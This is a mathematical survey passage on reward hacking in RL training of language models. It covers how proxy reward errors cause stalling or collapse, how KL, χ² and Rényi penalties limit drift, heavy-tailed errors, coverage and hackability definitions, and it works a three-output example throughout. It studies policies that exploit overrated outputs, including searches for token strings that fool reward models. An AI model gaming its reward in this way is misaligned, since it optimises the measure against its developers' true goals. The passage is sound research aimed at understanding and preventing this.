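| Wrong rating that is below the starting average | usually benign | the output attracts no probability |
| Wrong rating of an output that is rare at the start | benign for a limited time | the output's score barely moves |
| Mediocre output rated low, and more common than the best at the start | beneficial | the policy avoids a stall |

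A rating below the starting average can still do harm if the output is the best one, or if its features resemble those of highly rated outputs.

The classes depend on both the reward and the starting policy, but standard ranking accuracy doesn't account for the policy. Shang and colleagues therefore tested a version that doesn't count ranking mistakes when all the dispreferred outputs score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The modified accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than standard accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4.

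Their main theorem shows how training can stall when the best output, y*, is rare at the start, a mediocre output is much more common, and there is also a group of bad outputs. When training uses the true reward, the mediocre output's score rises faster than that of y*, because each score changes in proportion to its output's probability. The probability of y* falls until the policy almost always produces the mediocre output, at which point the gradient is tiny. Getting close to the best reward takes time at least of order π₀(y*)^(−14/13), where π₀(y*) is the starting probability of y*. If training instead uses a proxy that rates the mediocre output lowest, the time is at most of order π₀(y*)^(−1). The difference between the two times grows without bound as the starting probability of y* shrinks.

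Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.69 and 0.30. Training on the true rewards first raises B above 99% and takes about 1,450 units of time to bring A to 99%. If the proxy wrongly rates B at 0 instead of 0.6, A reaches 99% in about 150 units. For three outputs, the calculation with w shows that the stall grows like 1/π₀(y*)², much faster than the theorem's lower bound.

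The same theorem, with the two rewards swapped, covers the stalling error in the second row of the table. A poor output with a middling proxy reward can delay training for an arbitrarily long time, even though the best output has the highest proxy reward and training eventually reaches it.

Partial credit can cause this kind of stall. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, while the stricter reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Partial credit sometimes succeeded even when the starting rates were unequal. Partial credit can also help when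 the model almost never gets everything right at first, because the strict reward then gives it nothing to learn from.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

For a softmax policy with a separate score for each output, the squared gradient norm is the sum of π(y)²(r̂(y) − V̂)². Since π(y)² is at most π(y), this sum is at most the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's outputs. The policy therefore learns slowly from a reward model that gives nearly equal rewards to everything the policy usually produces, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

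In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for language models that generate text token by token. The time until the average reward rises by a given amount is at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is the starting reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Dividing v by 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by ten. They also show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost all pairs wrongly but gives a very high score to one good output.

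In the main experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained with several proxy reward models, and another reward model served as the "true" reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the proxy's starting variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward leveled off sooner than it did when trained on directly, and sometimes fell.

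The starting variance does not predict every delay. In the example with the rare A, the variance starts at 0.079 under the true rewards and at 0.010 when the proxy rates B at 0, yet training on the true rewards takes almost ten times as long. Shang and colleagues observe the same reversal in their theorem. The variance collapses during training, as the policy concentrates on the mediocre output.

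### How long an error on a rare output stays harmless

In the original example, C fits two rows of the classification because it is a poor output rated above the best one and is also rare at the start. The limit theorem implies that the error in its reward ruins the policy, while Shang and colleagues' theorem on rare outputs implies that the error is benign. Both are correct, because the first holds for unlimited training and the second for a fixed training time T.

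With separate scores, the theorem on rare outputs keeps the proxy-trained and truth-trained policies within a total variation distance ε up to time T if the wrongly rated outputs have a combined starting probability of at most

2ε / (D exp(10T)),

where D is the largest error in size. For C, with D = 1.2 and ε = 0.1, this covers the 0.28 units of time mentioned earlier. The two policies actually stay that close for about 3,070 units. To guarantee the same for just the first 150 units, the theorem would need a starting probability below about 10^(−652). It proves that a safe period exists but says almost nothing about its length.

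The calculation with w gives a more useful estimate. If C is rare at the start, it overtakes A at a time of about

(r̂_A − r̂_B) π_A π_B / (6 (r̂_C − r̂_A)² π_C²),

with all probabilities taken at the start. Making C ten times rarer, at 0.001, postpones the takeover from 3,100 to roughly 350,000 units. During that wait, A is the "mediocre" output from the proxy's point of view, so the stalling that slows training on a correct reward here protects the true reward.

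This protection is weaker if outputs share parameters. In Shang and colleagues' equation for linear features, an output's score also moves with the scores of outputs that have similar features, in proportion to those outputs' probabilities and advantages. So if the reward overrates a phrase or format that occurs in many responses, training can raise C's score without ever sampling C, and the relevant starting probability is how often the phrase or format occurs across all prompts. That may be why some of Egashira and colleagues' runs collapsed despite a low initial error rate.

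## Training with a KL penalty

Without a penalty, raising C's proxy reward from 0.99 to 1.01 lowers the true reward at the end of training from 1 to 0. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the same increase lowers it only from 0.956 to 0.950. Because the end point depends smoothly on the proxy when there is a penalty, we can calculate how far a reward error moves it.

### The optimum is a reweighted reference policy

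Penalized training maximizes

Σ_y π(y) r̂(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so r̂(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every output. Solving for π gives

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is concave in the probabilities, so there is no other maximum. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this an exponential tilt of the reference policy, and 1/β measures the strength of the tilt. The last column below gives the true reward at the optimum for a proxy without error.

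| β | A | B | C | True reward | True reward if r̂ = r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.300 | 0.690 | 0.010 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.597 | 0.016 | 0.745 | 0.754 |
| 0.2 | 0.713 | 0.222 | 0.065 | 0.847 | 0.905 |
| 0.1 | 0.776 | 0.033 | 0.191 | 0.796 | 0.984 |
| 0.05 | 0.355 | 0.0003 | 0.645 | 0.355 | 0.9997 |

As β goes to zero, C takes all the probability and the true reward goes to 0, as in training without a penalty. But C is 30 times rarer than A under the reference policy, and its lead in proxy reward makes up for this only when exp(0.2/β) exceeds 30, which means β below about 0.059. As β falls, the policy becomes worse than the untrained one before C overtakes A, at β ≈ 0.081. In tasks with many steps, a penalty on the individual actions can fail in this way too. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) constructs a task in which the true reward falls below its starting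 level despite such a penalty.

### How far a reward error can move the optimum

Let π̂ be the optimum for the proxy and π* the optimum for the true reward at the same β. Dividing one formula by the other gives

log(π̂(y)/π*(y)) = e(y)/β − log E_π*[exp(e/β)],

where E_π* is the average over outputs of π*. The last term lies between the smallest and the largest value of e/β. The log-ratio is therefore at most S/β in size, where S is the spread of the error. In the example with β = 1, C's log-ratio is 1.19, close to the limit of 1.2.

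To turn this into a loss, take the penalized true objective J(π), which is the average true reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref). Substituting the formula for π* gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

for any policy π. The loss caused by the reward error is therefore β KL(π̂‖π*). Rewriting the log-ratio with averages over π̂ instead of π* gives

KL(π̂‖π*) = log E_π̂[exp(−(e − ē)/β)],

where ē is the average error under π̂. Hoeffding's lemma covers exactly this kind of expression. If a random variable X has mean zero and its values span a range of at most S, then log E[exp(λX)] is at most λ²S²/8. With λ = −1/β (the sign does not matter), the divergence is at most S²/(8β²) and the loss in J at most

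S²/(8β).

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between two policies by the square root of half their KL divergence, so the drift in probabilities is at most S/(4β).

| β | Drift (total variation) | Limit S/(4β) | Loss in J | Limit S²/(8β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.30 | 0.008 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.064 | 1.5 | 0.064 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.191 | 3.0 | 0.208 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.645 | 6.0 | 0.722 | 3.6 |

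Total variation never exceeds 1, so the limit on drift is uninformative here for β below 0.3. A sharper version, tanh(S/(4β)), stays below 1, and a policy with two outputs can attain it. The limits are loose in this example because they allow for an error that affects half of the policy's outputs, while C is rare. For weak tilts, the error's variance is a better guide than its spread. According to *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a weak tilt produces a KL divergence of about half the squared tilt strength times the variance of the tilting score. For the error e, this gives a loss of about Var(e)/(2β). At β = 1, this estimate is 0.003 using the variance under π* and 0.011 using the variance under π̂, and the actual loss lies between them.

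The limit on the loss has the same form as the error floor ζ²/(2μ) from biased gradient descent, with S/2 as the bias ζ and β as the curvature μ. The forms match because the penalty supplies curvature. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least half the square of the summed absolute differences in probability, so β times the divergence curves at least as strongly as a quadratic with curvature β. The quadratic example drifted by b/μ, and here the summed differences are at most (S/2)/β, so total variation is at most S/(4β). Without a penalty, the curvature is zero and the limit is infinite. The curvature exists only in the space of probabilities, and gradients in the space of softmax scores still vanish near deterministic policies.

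These limits concern the penalized objective and the probabilities. The most true reward that a given drift can lose has to be calculated separately. For weak tilts, *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) bounds this loss by the tilt strength times a term that grows with the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs. An audit of ordinary outputs is therefore informative when the penalty is strong. In the example, the first-order estimate of the loss is 0.0086/β. At β = 1 this is close to the actual loss of 0.0083, but at β = 0.05 the estimate is 0.17 and the actual loss is 0.645.

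### Where the true reward turns down

In the table, the true reward rises until β is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.1 and then falls. Differentiating the optimum shows why. As 1/β increases, log π_β(y) changes at the rate r̂(y) − V̂, so the average true reward V changes at the rate

dV/d(1/β) = Σ_y π_β(y) (r̂(y) − V̂) r(y) = Cov(r, r̂),

with the covariance taken under the current optimum π_β. A weaker penalty raises the true reward exactly as long as this covariance is positive. Shapira and colleagues prove a related formula for the total change from the reference policy in any bounded property of the outputs, such as agreement with a false belief. The change equals the property's covariance with exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy, divided by the average of exp(r̂/β). For a weak tilt, that is about 1/β times the property's covariance with the proxy reward itself.

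Cov(r, r̂) is also a sum over pairs of outputs. Each pair contributes the product of its two probabilities, its true reward gap and its proxy reward gap. In the running example,

Cov(r, r̂) = 0.16 π_A π_B − 0.20 π_A π_C − 0.36 π_B π_C.

At the reference policy this sum is 0.030, nearly all of it from A and B. As the tilt grows, B becomes rarer, which shrinks the positive term, while C becomes more common. The sum reaches zero at β ≈ 0.162, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.764, 0.148 and 0.088 and the true reward peaks at 0.853. The proxy still orders about 59% of the pairs of different outputs correctly there, so a ranking accuracy above one half does not show that further training helps. Estimating the covariance would require true-reward ratings of fresh samples from the current policy.

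Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call such a peak the hacking threshold. They distinguish four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. Their theorem that no other pattern is possible for any bounded true reward is too strong. A counterexample has four outputs with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities proportional to 1, e^(−3), e^(−12) and e^(−27). As 1/β increases from 0 to 6, 12 and 24, the average true reward rises from 0.05 to 0.91, falls to 0.09, and rises again to 0.9999. The four patterns are the only possible ones if the true reward, as a function of the proxy reward, changes direction at most once. The running example meets this condition, but checking it for a language model requires knowing the true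 reward.

If the covariance is negative at the reference policy, even a weak tilt lowers the expected true reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) therefore allows a tilt of zero, which leaves the reference policy unchanged, or a negative one, which favors outputs with low proxy rewards. If the proxy equals the true reward, the covariance is a variance, so it cannot be negative. This agrees with a lemma of Gans that tilting by an accurate reward never makes good outputs less likely.

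### Errors without a bound

The drift limits require a finite spread S. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with no upper bound. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the average of exp(r̂/β) under that policy is infinite for every β, so the closed-form optimum does not exist.

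Kwa and colleagues prove that policies then exist with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose that under the original policy, the proxy reward exceeds x with probability x^(−3), for x above 1. A new policy raises the total probability of rewards above 10,000 from 10^(−12) to 0.001 and otherwise behaves almost the same. Its average proxy reward rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.02. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to 0.00001 instead gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.0003. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average true reward changes by at most 0.001 in the first case and 0.00001 in the second. With an exponential tail, e^(−x), raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 to 0.001 would require a divergence of about 10.

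The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They think the proxy reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might rise too.

For light-tailed errors they have a reassuring result. If the error is independent of the true reward, both are light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward at the optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero. (The tails must be thinner than every exponential for this. With a tail of e^(−x), the optimum already ceases to exist at β = 1.)

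Independence is the doubtful assumption, and weaker versions of it fail. In one of their counterexamples, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then unbiased at every level of true reward and has light tails. Yet the outputs with extremely high proxy rewards almost all owe them to the error, so their true reward never averages more than 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

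Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, do not assume that the true reward and the error are independent. When the two are jointly normal, selecting outputs with ever higher proxy rewards raises the true reward in proportion to Var(r) + Cov(r, e), which is positive whenever the true reward varies more than the error. This sum equals Cov(r, r̂), which tilting leaves unchanged for normal variables, so the true reward never reverses direction. In their other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true reward is smallest. Selection then drives the true reward to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had linked the harm to the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, but when the error depends on the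 true reward, the tail alone does not determine how bad the result is. The running example shows this with a bounded error, since C is both the most overrated output and the worst one.

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. On 16,000 responses generated by Llama-7B-chat, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the distribution of its scores was ambiguous, while the scores of a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B looked normal. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would result in a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered only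 a tiny part of the possible strings.

A model with a limited response length has finitely many outputs, so S is finite and the optimum exists. Heavy tails then mean in practice that S is too large for the drift limits to say anything. (The term has other uses. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, apply it to rewards between 0 and 1 when many outputs score close to 1.)

Later work also found that open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, therefore raised rewards to powers of up to 10, which makes the tails heavy but preserves the rewards' order. When they trained on these rewards with a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. They also trained a policy to find token strings that fool a reward model, and the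 rewards became heavy-tailed without any transformation.

Their remedy is the Rényi divergence of an order α above 1,

D_α(π‖π_ref) = log(Σ_y π(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α)) / (α − 1),

which charges much more for large probability ratios. For the two policies constructed above, the divergence of order 2 is 13.8 and 18.4, although their KL divergences are 0.02 and 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the rise in the proxy reward, provided that its tail is no heavier than exp(−x^θ) for some θ above zero. The guarantee covers the proxy, so the true reward can still fall. In their runs with orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score usually rose and then leveled off. They used β = 1 throughout, and the Rényi divergence for these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come simply from a stronger penalty.

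### What the penalty itself displaces

Even with a perfect reward model, the KL penalty would keep the trained policy from being optimal. In the example, a perfect reward model (r̂ = r) would reduce the regret only from 0.255 to 0.246 at β = 1, but from 0.204 to 0.016 at β = 0.1.

The covariance identity also gives the penalty's share of the loss. With a perfect proxy, the expected true reward rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the reward's variance, so the gain from lowering β is the integral of that variance over 1/β. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this formula for continuous outputs whose reward depends on one direction. If the reward falls off quadratically around its maximum, the variance is about β²/2 for small β, and integrating it gives a loss of about β/2. With discrete outputs, the loss shrinks much faster as β falls. In the example,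 it is roughly 0.92 exp(−0.4/β) for small β, because B has to overcome a fixed gap in reward.

A different kind of displacement matters if the policy is supposed to reproduce the range of people's preferences instead of always giving the best answer. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) aim for a policy that chooses each of two responses at the same rate as the raters. With β = 1 and a perfect Bradley–Terry reward, the trained policy's odds for one response over another are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference policy's odds. In the running example, raters choose A over B 60% of the time. The reference policy gives A 30% of the probability that A and B share, and penalized training on the true reward raises this to 39%, so B stays ahead. If the reference policy's share is close to 0 or 1, training hardly changes it,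 whatever the raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

Such lopsided shares are common. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, because each additional token lowers a response's probability. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the effect, and early stopping only reduces it.

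Xiao and colleagues instead replace the penalty with an entropy bonus, so the optimum no longer depends on the reference policy. On OPT-1.3B, the entropy bonus alone produced unreadable text, with a perplexity of about 2,344 compared with about 7 for the KL penalty. (Perplexity measures how improbable each token is on average.) A version that keeps the reference policy for responses to which that policy assigns low probability reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. In the running example, an entropy bonus at β = 1 would give C 42% of the probability instead of 1.6%. The reference policy's low probability for C is part of the displacement, but it also protects the policy from the error in C's reward.

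### Runs that stop short of the optimum

All of these results describe the exact optimum, which nobody can compute for a language model. Khalaf and colleagues explain that choosing the next token from the tilted policy would require a sum over all possible continuations. Their sampling method comes close to the optimum by drawing a random number of responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence from the reference policy is less than 0.007 above that of the tilted policy with the same average proxy reward. Gradient training also only approximates the optimum, and Shapira and colleagues expect a good approximation only near convergence and with a sufficiently flexible model.

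Before convergence, the two can differ greatly. A tilt multiplies each output's probability by a factor that does not depend on how rare the output is, whereas a gradient step changes its score in proportion to its probability. With the penalty, s(y) changes at the rate

π(y) × (u(y) − ū), where u(y) = r̂(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

and ū is the policy's average of u. At the start the log term is zero, so the first steps are the same as without a penalty.

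In the running example with β = 0.05, small noiseless steps bring the true reward to about 0.987 after 150 units of time, well above the best tilted policy's 0.853. The policy's KL divergence is then about 1.07. The tilted policy with the same divergence has a slightly higher proxy reward (1.01 instead of 0.99) but a true reward of only 0.82. If training continues, C overtakes A after roughly 900 units, compared with 3,100 without a penalty, and by about 1,000 the true reward is close to its final value of 0.355. C overtakes A sooner with the penalty because the penalty also discourages making C rarer than it was under the reference policy.

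With a weak penalty, very different policies can have nearly the same value of the training objective, so that value gives little indication of how far a policy is from the optimum. By the identity for J, with the proxy in place of the true reward, a policy that falls short of the best penalized proxy objective by δ has a KL divergence of exactly δ/β from the tilted optimum. At time 150 the shortfall is only 0.053. With β = 0.05, this gives a divergence of about 1.05, and the true rewards of the time-150 policy and the tilted optimum differ by 0.63. Lowering β increases the drift that a reward error can cause at the optimum, and it also makes the optimum a less accurate predictor of where a run of limited length stops.

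## How much true reward can be lost

A drift in probabilities matters because of the true reward it costs. The simplest limit on that cost requires only the spread S of the reward error. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average proxy reward and π* the one with the highest average true reward. Since V = V̂ − ē,

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [ē(π̂) − ē(π*)]

≤ ē(π̂) − ē(π*)

≤ S.

The first bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ maximizes the proxy. In the running example, the brackets are −0.2 and 1.2, so the regret is 1.0 and the limit is 1.2. The limit is nearly exact when the wrong output's proxy reward is only slightly higher than the right output's. For example, if C's proxy reward is 1.01, the spread is 1.01 and the regret is still 1.0. If training stops δ short of the best proxy reward, the limit rises by at most δ.

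If a task has H steps and each step earns its own reward, errors can add up. If the error has a spread of S per step, its spread over the whole episode is at most HS, and so is the regret. With a spread of 0.02 per step, the regret can reach a full point over 50 steps. With a discount factor γ, the multiplier is 1/(1 − γ) instead of H, or 100 for γ = 0.99. One bad decision is enough to cause the worst case, such as a first action that leads into a loop where the proxy overrates every later step. The multiplier doesn't apply when a reward model scores a finished chat response once, however many tokens the response contains.

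These limits are worst cases over all errors of a given spread. They are hard to use because nobody can measure the largest error over all possible outputs, though developers can measure the average error on a sample.

### Average error and coverage

Let P be the distribution of the outputs on which the developers train or test the reward model, and ε the average size of the error under P. For any policy π,

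Σ π(y)|e(y)| = Σ P(y) (π(y)/P(y)) |e(y)| ≤ K(π) ε,

where K(π) is the largest ratio π(y)/P(y) over all outputs. Using this for both policies in the proof above gives

regret ≤ (K(π̂) + K(π*)) ε.

The ratio measures coverage, or how well the data represent a policy's outputs. The data need to cover both policies. If outputs of π̂ are missing, the proxy may overrate them without anyone noticing. It may also underrate outputs of π* that the data lack.

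In the running example, with the reference policy as P, the average error is only 0.012 and the proxy orders about 95% of sampled distinct pairs correctly. But a policy that always answers C has a ratio of 1/0.01 = 100, and the proxy overrates it by exactly 100 × 0.012 = 1.2. The policy that always answers A has a ratio of 3.3, so the limit on regret is (100 + 3.3) × 0.012 = 1.24. A KL penalty helps by limiting the ratio. At the penalized optimum for β = 0.1, the ratio for C is 19 and the average error under the optimized policy is 0.23.

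No average error above zero is small enough to guarantee low regret for every data distribution. If C's reference probability is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and B takes up the difference, the average error falls to 0.00012 and the proxy orders 99.95% of distinct pairs correctly, yet the regret of the proxy's best policy is still 1.0. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues use normalized regret, which is regret divided by the difference between the best and worst achievable values, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy explain in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). That difference is 1 in the example, so regret and normalized regret are equal.

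If the data distribution is fixed before the error level is chosen, and it gives every output a probability of at least p, the regret is at most ε/p, so a small enough error guarantees low regret. For the three outputs, an average error of 0.001 would limit the regret to 0.1. The guarantee is useless for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^469 responses of 100 tokens, which puts p below 10^(−469).

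Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a stronger version for continuous worlds. They describe each state of the world by n numbers between 0 and 1, and let human value be any continuous function that ranges from 0 to 1. A proxy passes their test if the share of sampled states where it differs from human value by more than a chosen tolerance is below a chosen limit. However strict the tolerance and the limit, some proxy that passes is catastrophic, meaning that any process that concentrates on the proxy's highest values drives human value to its minimum. They construct this proxy by adding a thin spike at the worst state, and the result holds for any sampling density. Sampling the worst state every time would rule out total catastrophe, but the spike could then be placed at a nearby state that is almost as bad.

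In a finite world, the spike can be a single state. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four settings, one of which causes a crash. A proxy reward that is correct for the other three settings but highest for the crash is wrong about 25% of the settings. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so the same failure requires an error rate of only about one in a million.

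In their finite model, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about more states if people regard many states as perfect. If 20 of 100 states have the top value of 1, and human value takes at least three different levels, such a proxy must be wrong about at least 21 states, because it has to undervalue all 20 perfect states and overrate a bad one. This assumes that proxy values, like human values, cannot exceed 1. A proxy that does exceed 1, like the one in the running example, can be catastrophic when it is wrong about only one state.

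### Distance from the reference policy

The largest ratio is a crude measure, since it depends on a single output. Overall distances between policies give other limits. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, bounds the proxy gap, which is V̂ − V or, in the notation used here, ē. If the error has spread S, moving from the reference policy to π changes the gap by at most

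S √(KL(π‖π_ref)/2).

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, because the average of any function changes by at most its spread times the total variation distance.

If the typical size of the error is known as well as its spread, the χ² divergence gives a better limit. It is

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1,

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap changes by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy, which is 0.119 in the example.

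| Policy | Actual rise in the gap | χ² limit | KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| penalized optimum, β = 1 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| penalized optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.258 | 0.93 |
| always C | 1.188 | 1.188 | 1.82 |

The χ² limit is tighter because it accounts for the error being rare. It is exact for the last policy, which puts all its probability on the one output with an error.

All of these are worst cases for a given distance, and a greater distance need not mean a larger gap. In Wahi's counterexample, three outputs start out equally likely and all have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second a reward of 1. Moving the policy to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) produces a KL divergence of 0.28 and lowers the gap from 0.33 to 0.15. Moving it instead to (0.33, 0.40, 0.27) produces a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the gap to 0.40.

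Another example from Wahi has five outputs and two proxies. One proxy overrates two rare outputs, and its average error on ordinary outputs is 0.054. The other gives 0.9 to a worthless output that makes up half of the reference policy's responses, for an average error of 0.46. Selecting the highest-scoring of n samples under the first proxy raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10 as n grows. Under the second proxy, it lowers the true reward from the start. An audit of ordinary outputs would easily catch the second proxy but might well approve the first, even though both eventually lower the true reward.

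### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* starts from the correlation c between true and proxy reward under the reference policy, instead of limiting the error. It calls a proxy hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy in the example is hackable because full optimization lowers the true reward from 0.714 to 0, even though the correlation is 0.81.

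With σ and σ̂ for the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, the main theorem is

(V(π) − V(π_ref))/σ ≥ (1/c) [(V̂(π) − V̂(π_ref))/σ̂ − √((1 − c²) χ²(π‖π_ref))].

We can prove this by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder u with mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy's average of u is at most √χ². Solving for the true reward gives the theorem.

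| Policy | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| penalized optimum, β = 1 | +0.020 | +0.031 |
| penalized optimum, β = 0.1 | +0.076 | +0.082 |
| penalized optimum, β = 0.05 | −0.397 | −0.359 |
| always C | −0.812 | −0.714 |

So the theorem can certify an improvement, and here it correctly separates the two helpful penalties from the one that is too weak. It motivates maximizing the proxy reward minus σ̂√(1 − c²) times √χ². The χ² divergence grows with the ratio π/π_ref, while the KL divergence grows only with its logarithm, so a χ² penalty penalizes a move to outputs that are very rare under π_ref much more strongly. In a language-model test, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, the best χ² penalty raised that reward from 16.37 to 16.94, and the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The difference between them is small compared with the drop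 to 9.16 when training used no penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the exact worst case over all true rewards that have a given mean, variance and correlation with the proxy. In the rescaled units it is

c m − √(1 − c²) √(χ² − m²),

where m is the new policy's average proxy reward. With three outputs, only two true rewards meet the conditions, and the one in the example is the less favorable, so this formula reproduces the table's last column exactly.

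Both guarantees require the reference policy to give some probability to every output the new policy can produce. The correlation doesn't cover outputs that the reference policy never produces, and Liu and colleagues note that the true reward can be arbitrarily low there. A softmax policy gives every output some probability, so it formally meets the condition, but χ² can still be enormous. The correlation is also hard to estimate. In the running example, a sample of 50 reference outputs contains no C about 60% of the time, and a developer who rated such a sample would find a correlation of 1.

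In tasks with many steps, *Correlated Proxies* computes χ² between occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. Small changes in individual action probabilities can add up to large changes in occupancy. A policy with a 1% chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making one within 100 steps. The paper proves that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee any level of true reward. For a chat response that the reward model scores as a whole, a penalty on occupancy measures is the same as one on action probabilities.

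### Misranked policies and the angle between rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether these problems could be avoided with a proxy that is coarser than the true reward but never contradicts it. It calls two rewards hackable if they order some pair of policies in opposite ways. This is a weaker condition than the one in *Correlated Proxies*, since neither policy has to be optimal. If the set of policies contains an open region, so that all small changes in the action probabilities are possible, the only unhackable proxies are those that order all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all policies the same.

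This happens because average reward is linear in the probabilities. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a proxy gives them 1, 0.5 and 0, which preserves their order. A policy that answers A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time earns 0.55 under both rewards. Always answering B earns 0.6 in true reward but 0.5 under the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because those sets also contain open regions.

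By contrast, in any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither orders the policies exactly as the true reward does nor rates them all the same. Such a proxy may ignore some differences in true reward, and it may also rank one policy above another when the true reward rates them equally. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

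The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but not how much true reward is lost. The proxy with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 still gives A the highest reward, so its regret is zero. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use an angle to measure how much two rewards differ. They treat each reward as a vector, remove the part that cannot affect the order of policies, and measure the angle between what remains. For a single choice, removing that part means subtracting each reward's unweighted average over the outputs. An angle of zero means the two rewards order all policies identically.

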